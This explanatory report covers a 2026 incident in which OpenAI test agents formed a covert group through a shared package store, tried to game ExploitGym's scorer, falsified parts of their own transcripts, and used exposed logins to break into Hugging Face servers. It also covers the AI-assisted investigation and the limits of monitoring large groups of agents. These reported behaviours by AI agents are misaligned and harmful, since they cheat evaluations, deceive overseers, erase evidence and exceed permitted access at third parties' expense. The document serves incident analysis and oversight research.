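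The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections, too short for anyone to answer. Agents overwrote one another's work, and on 13 July one accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action it had not intended. After that, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove who had written a message, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

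### Why one transcript did not reveal the group

One of the group's projects shows how little a single transcript could reveal. The agents wanted to know how the automatic scorer judged their work, but the scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and could no longer act. On 9 July, agent 49903 suggested that agents about to finish could arrange for information about the scorer to reach the board afterwards. Doing this could make an agent fail its own task, and the agent would gain nothing from the information.

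A few agents tried it, but interest faded. The coordinator revived the project by assigning agents to run it and telling them to recruit others whose budgets were nearly used up. On 11 July, a recruit called URI23816B, helped by several others, got part of the command that started the scorer onto the board.

Someone who read only the recruit's transcript would have seen an agent risk its own task for no apparent benefit. They would have needed the coordinator's transcript to learn why the project was under way and 49903's to learn where the idea came from. Later agents used the result, which appeared on the board after the recruit had submitted its work.

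Spot checks would probably have missed the group. Most of the agents never found the board (thezvi, 2026, *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*). If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the board. The chance that ten randomly chosen transcripts would include none of those agents is at least 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. Many of the transcripts were also millions of tokens long.

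The board would have revealed the group much sooner. It listed requests, replies and assignments in one place, so it was a rough record of the group's work. But to read it, someone at OpenAI had to know that messages between agents were in a store for software.

Agents could also influence others they had no direct contact with. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator control. A record of only the agents running that day would not have shown where the material came from.

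### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the flaw.

The agents could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, but the agents spent days trying to get around it, and some learned to falsify parts of their own records.

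The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face logins that their owners had exposed online. Early the next day the same agent got a Hugging Face server to release private data, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join in. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been active on the board for some hours took part. They eventually ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI.

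METR had an AI analyst sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not check the sorting in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| To obtain shared equipment or logins | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
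| Because another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The analyst judged that the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or other runs for about 30. OpenAI describes the motive more simply, saying the agents were trying "to cheat by finding the solutions online". The two readings overlap, since most agents wanted both, but METR's fits the order of events better, because the agents could already produce the flags and many were sure that their tasks had no proper solution to steal. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports the same point from METR and Redwood, who said that nearly all of the agents' effort went into convincing the scorer that they had obtained their flags legitimately.

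OpenAI and METR agree that impossible tasks mattered a great deal. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up on the board as a task that some model had solved. This does not prove that impossibility itself drove the agents to the board. Some unsolved tasks may only be very hard, and an agent that solves its task quickly has less time to go looking for other ways to pass. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board. An impossible task and a large budget probably reinforced each other, since the agent had no legitimate way to finish and plenty of time to look for another.

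Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a few held back. One refused to take part after deciding that the activity was malicious. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when a second agent vetoed it as social engineering (tricking people into giving access).

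No agent alerted a person, so OpenAI got no warning from them, although some had seen the problem clearly. METR's search found only three to six that considered doing so. Some thought it was not their job or saw no way to do it, and others reported their concerns to the message board instead.

OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack either. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

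### Outlier or pattern

OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It also found that training had encouraged the behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes this led them to improvise their own channels when the tool was missing.

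These findings weaken the case that the incident was an outlier, though the scale of the attack may have been exceptional. If training rewards agents for breaking out and for working together, agents given impossible tasks will sooner or later do both at once. The agents also built a second board about a day after testing resumed. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up such boards since at least May, and METR notes that other companies' agents have done so too. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during testing.

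METR puts more weight on the setting. Thousands of agents with the same problem ran at once, shared a store and had large budgets, so they could attempt projects that even a very long-running agent probably could not have managed alone. METR did not investigate how training had shaped the agents, which was outside its remit, so OpenAI's account of training has no independent check. But the account is easier to believe because it does not flatter the company.

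Outside critics mostly blame the people and procedures around the agents. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. Forlini calls the monitoring inadequate and notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. thezvi found that OpenAI did little in its report to examine its own decisions or safety culture.

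OpenAI's remedies address both the agents and the staff. The company is restricting network access, training models to distrust instructions from unverified sources, and extending its monitoring of written reasoning to training and testing. It says that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but an alert is useful only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, the on-call staff knew about a message board and let the test continue.

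The change in procedure may therefore matter more than the extra monitoring. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must report to more senior people, including unauthorised coordination between agents. A rule like that would have covered what the team saw in late May.

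It is less clear how staff would recognise the next group. Agents may coordinate through something other than a package store, and a monitor that reads one run at a time may find nothing serious in any of them. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who worked on METR's report, concluded that there are no good methods yet for understanding or overseeing what large groups of agents are doing and trying to achieve.

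## How AI analysts were used to reconstruct the incident

Three outside researchers used other AI agents to read the records and find out what the 1,200 agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board.

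Three people could not have read all the transcripts. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens each, they would contain about 975 million words in total. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them.

The researchers therefore relied on analysis agents, AI agents that read and report on the records of other agents. These ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and often managed several layers of sub-agents. OpenAI provided the model for free, and METR estimates that its usage was worth about $400,000. OpenAI also raised the researchers' processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third, which cut the minimum time to read 1.3 billion tokens once from about 33 minutes to about three.

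### Finding out what was missing

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. It had chosen them by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. A search like this tends to find agents that did what the searcher already knows about.

On the second visit, the researchers tested how much the transcripts covered. They took 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. An analysis agent searched the transcripts for the writers of those 15 messages and found the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found the writers of six, so the analysis agent had missed half of them. OpenAI then ran a larger test and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

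METR warned in its draft that important events could be missing. OpenAI responded by collecting 1,196 transcripts with a simpler search that picked out every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location. Some of these transcripts were already in the first set.

The researchers repeated the test on the third visit. An analysis agent traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that posted them and identified a likely writer for six more. Most of the missing actions came after a transcript broke off or in a period that was erased when an agent's sandbox reset. These resets also wiped recent activity from the agent's own memory, and one agent found messages on the board that it had written but did not remember.

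METR concludes from this test that it has transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and that those transcripts record a bit over 90% of that activity. With a sample of 100, finding 99 writers is compatible with a true share just under 95%, and finding 93 actions is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate, based only on the resets, put the activity lost to them at 3 to 4%.

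The fuller set also changed the findings. After the second visit, the researchers were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. They learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

### Sorting and tracing the messages

Most entries on the board were fragments of files, because agents had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. The analysis agents wrote text patterns to sort the entries. For example, an entry with "ASK" after the usual prefix counted as a question, and one with "HOLD" there counted as coordination.

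| Type of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Fragments of files | 1,048,169 |
| Information or ideas | 37,597 |
| Questions or requests | 19,327 |
| Results | 6,753 |
| Coordination | 3,854 |
| Automatic logs | 3,146 |
| Unsorted | 81,751 |

The fragments came from 5,855 files. The analysis agents put the fragments in order and decoded 4,489 of the files. Decoding is a fairly good check on the sorting, because unrelated fragments would rarely combine into a working file. The researchers had no comparable check for the other types, though they looked at samples.

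Sorting entries by their opening words does not show what a message was for, and many messages were strings of abbreviations that made sense only to an agent in the middle of a task. METR therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol work through the transcripts one context window (the text a model can take in at once) at a time. In each window, the model picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read, and summarised them using the surrounding text. The analysis agents then matched messages to their writers and readers. This let the researchers follow a project from the agent that proposed it to the coordinator that revived it and the recruits that carried it out.

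The matching produced about 110,000 messages, although the board held only a little over 70,000 messages and files. METR thinks that much of the excess consists of messages that agents tried and failed to post. An analysis agent then divided the agents' work into 56 types, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned each message to one. The researchers merged two of the types, attempts to trick the scorer and attempts to alter transcripts, because the model was so unreliable at telling them apart. They did this work at the last minute and never checked how much of the surrounding text the model had received. Their hourly charts of what the agents were working on depend on these labels, so the broad shifts in the charts are more trustworthy than the exact proportions.

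The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol sweep the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as taking part in the attack or considering whether to alert a person. It listed the most relevant moments in each context window, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated examples and a random selection of others, looked up some of the transcripts and wrote a report.

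The figure of about 700 attackers comes from one of these sweeps. Such counts can depend heavily on the instructions. A sweep with a narrow definition found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier sweeps with looser definitions gave about 50%. The researchers did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps.

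### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover these with the time and computing power available. However, the agents sometimes saw the real time, for instance when they ran a command that displays the date or received a dated reply from a website. Often they saw it only because they had reached the internet without permission.

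The researchers used these moments as fixed points. If an agent saw the time *t*₀, and *n* steps later saw the time *t*₁, then the estimated time of the *k*th step in between is

*t* = *t*₀ + (*k*/*n*) × (*t*₁ − *t*₀).

If the fixed points are 12:00 and 12:10, with 20 steps between them, the formula assigns the fifth step a time of 12:02:30. It treats all steps as equally long, so if a single download took eight of those ten minutes, some of the estimates would be off by several minutes.

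To test the method, METR removed one known time at a time and estimated it from the others. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the test works only where other known times are nearby, and the estimates are least reliable where there are none.

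The researchers also checked their timings by asking OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Their figures were right to within a few seconds for the ten actions at which an agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten that fell between such moments. The sample was small, but the analysis agents had not produced the records used for the check.

An error of a few minutes in the estimated times can change which agent appears to have influenced which, though it hardly matters for an attack that lasted days. In their transcripts, at least three agents seem to have falsified a result before the agent whose version the others adopted did. Either nobody noticed the earlier attempts or the estimated times are wrong. Where one agent read another's message, the researchers knew the message came first and did not have to rely on the times.

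### What the analysis agents got wrong

An analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, told to look for anything interesting, found some real conflicts between agents but also made many claims that did not hold up.

A misleading tone is harder to catch than errors like these, which someone with the data can find by counting again. During the attack, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and labelled it as temporary network diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote up this episode did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second analysis agent to review the write-up, that agent suggested the first might have overstated the problem,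 because the other agents on the board had approved the change and, as far as the attacking agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too.

The researchers found no outright lie in either account, but they did find that GPT-5.6 Sol often took on the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They worry that its summaries made the agents seem more honest or more impressive than they were.

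A second review is much less useful when it comes from the same model. Suppose two reviewers each overlook 20% of deceptive acts. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of the acts will get past both, but if they make the same mistakes, the second review adds nothing. A model from another company might have made different mistakes, but METR names only OpenAI models in its account of the analysis.

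The analysis agents also wrote well over a thousand pages, too much for anyone to check. The pages were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The researchers read many of the board's messages themselves, along with parts of many transcripts. But an analysis agent had usually selected those parts, so the researchers were unlikely to see an event that the agents had overlooked.

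Better instructions helped somewhat. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but says that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the days available. That is hard to dispute and is a good reason to use analysis agents, but it doesn't make everything they report trustworthy. Their estimates of coverage and timing deserve more confidence than their accounts of what agents intended, because the researchers could check the estimates against other evidence.

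### An analyst that was also a participant

About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model the researchers then used to investigate it. Those agents had cooperated with others in activity they knew was unwanted, so METR could not rule out that the analysis agents lied or deliberately misled the researchers. It adds that reading the transcripts might have made the analysis agents more likely to collude with the agents they were studying. The researchers noticed no specific lies, but they are not confident that they would have noticed them.

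The charitable summaries do not need such a sinister explanation, since a model that adopts the viewpoint of whatever it reads would write them too. But a reader could not tell from the summaries which explanation was correct. Researchers could measure the problem by giving the analysis agents transcripts in which people had already identified every deceptive act, then counting how many the agents reported. Researchers who plant hidden behaviour in models test their investigators in much the same way. The test would not catch a model that recognised it, but it would at least show how often ordinary bias leads the agents to leave out something serious.

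This uncertainty matters most for the finding that the agents rarely tried to deceive people. That finding rests largely on sweeps by GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned up only rare and fairly weak examples, such as the misleading label on the malicious change. An earlier sweep for deception had missed the falsified transcripts.

### Records that the agents had altered

A transcript should show what an agent did and what result it got. METR found that agents had falsified some of the results in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases it detected were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". The true number is probably somewhat higher, because its search missed some cases, including one by the agent that founded the message board.

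In their written reasoning, the agents always aimed to fool the automated scorer, never the people who might investigate later, but an altered record can mislead both. If the searcher's transcript in the earlier desk order example falsely showed that it had opened this year's price list, the decisive error would seem to be at step 2, where the searcher reported the wrong price. The developer would then try to improve how the agent reads prices, when the real fault was in how it chose its source. Even a complete log and a perfect method of failure attribution would not prevent this.

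The researchers looked for subtler falsification and found none. They accept that a sufficiently skilful agent might leave no sign of it in the transcript. But they argue that the step from the crude tests they saw to undetectable falsification is a large one, so they would expect to find some cases in between. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a search by analysis agents that had missed even some of the crude tests.

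Many agents also aimed to erase evidence of their earlier actions. METR found no case in which they succeeded. Agents did edit some log files, but the transcripts the researchers read did not come from those files. The message board is less reliable evidence than the transcripts, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the store that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages, partly because they had little reason to, but cannot rule it out.

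An investigator can reduce this risk by comparing records held by different parties. An agent that falsifies its own transcript does not change what another agent read or what Hugging Face's servers recorded. The market-wide audit trail for US shares has a similar safeguard, because both the sender and the receiver of an order must report it. The comparison is weaker evidence if the same agents can alter both records, so developers would do well to copy every action, as it happens, to a system the agents cannot reach.

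Agents also communicated outside the main board, leaving messages elsewhere in the package store and exchanging files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the messages that passed through the store, and METR found that the other channels probably carried only a small minority of the total.

### Motives that only the reasoning revealed

Most of what the investigation established about the agents' motives comes from their written reasoning. An agent that searches Hugging Face for records of earlier test runs may want to copy a solution or to learn how the scorer works, and its actions look the same in both cases. The reasoning usually shows which motive the agent had, provided it faithfully describes why the agent acted.

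Even in July, the reasoning was sometimes hard to follow. METR marks some phrases in its paraphrases as guesses, and it could not work out what one agent meant by asking others to explore an "expected leak".

Future investigators may have less AI reasoning to read. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats understanding an incident afterwards as part of overseeing AI, and warns that several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

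One sign is that models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. In the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text in the first stage of training. Every developer is trying to improve that prediction, so the ability will probably keep growing.

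A 40-minute problem is small compared with an attack that took days to plan and carry out, and agents working together would still have to write messages to one another. But deciding whether to join an attack may take less thought than a hard maths problem, so an agent's transcript could include its plans and messages but not its reasons. The researchers could then still have counted the attackers, but could have said much less about why they attacked. A model that can reason silently does not always do so, and the tests do not show how often agents would leave out their reasons in practice.

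### Access, redaction and independence

On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering matters such as which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the ExploitGym test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

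METR found that it had, mainly because so many tasks were impossible. The question was fair, and the evidence for the answer is strong. But the agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The researchers could therefore identify faults in the test but not in how OpenAI had trained the models.

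They also could not experiment on the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that even its own researchers could not use it. So nobody could, for example, rerun the agents with only solvable tasks to see whether they still formed a group. The investigators had to infer causes from records, as the regulators did after the 2010 crash.

The researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They asked for data, questioned nine of the company's researchers in some depth, and lost access to the transcripts when they left the building. Some details therefore remain unsettled. For example, other agents pressed one agent to sacrifice its own task for an experiment, and its reasoning suggests that it agreed, but METR could not confirm that it did so.

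OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It withheld details of how the main model was trained and used, and of how often the agents' sandboxes reset. It also allowed only thirty verbatim passages of reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, so METR paraphrased others. METR states at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but the statement gave METR a way to warn them if OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important.

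METR took no payment apart from free use of the model. But it says in a footnote that it depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it knew its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It admits that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims.

Some critics refused to call the inquiry independent because OpenAI had chosen the period, supplied the data, and could delete text or choose not to invite the researchers back. One argued that the researchers should have withdrawn once they learned that agents had begun coordinating before the main study period. Others shared many of these complaints but preferred a restricted outside account to having only OpenAI's.

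The findings show little sign that OpenAI steered them. METR published much that embarrassed the company and gave a different account of the agents' main motive. It also obtained more than four times as many transcripts after its tests showed that most of the relevant activity was missing. The critics' stronger objection is that OpenAI did not allow anyone outside the company to ask certain questions.

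One critic proposed a law that would give investigators of serious AI incidents the same access and editorial freedom as those who investigate air crashes in the United States. They could demand the transcripts from May and June, and those from the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They would still need AI to read the transcripts, and would have to decide which company's model to trust.
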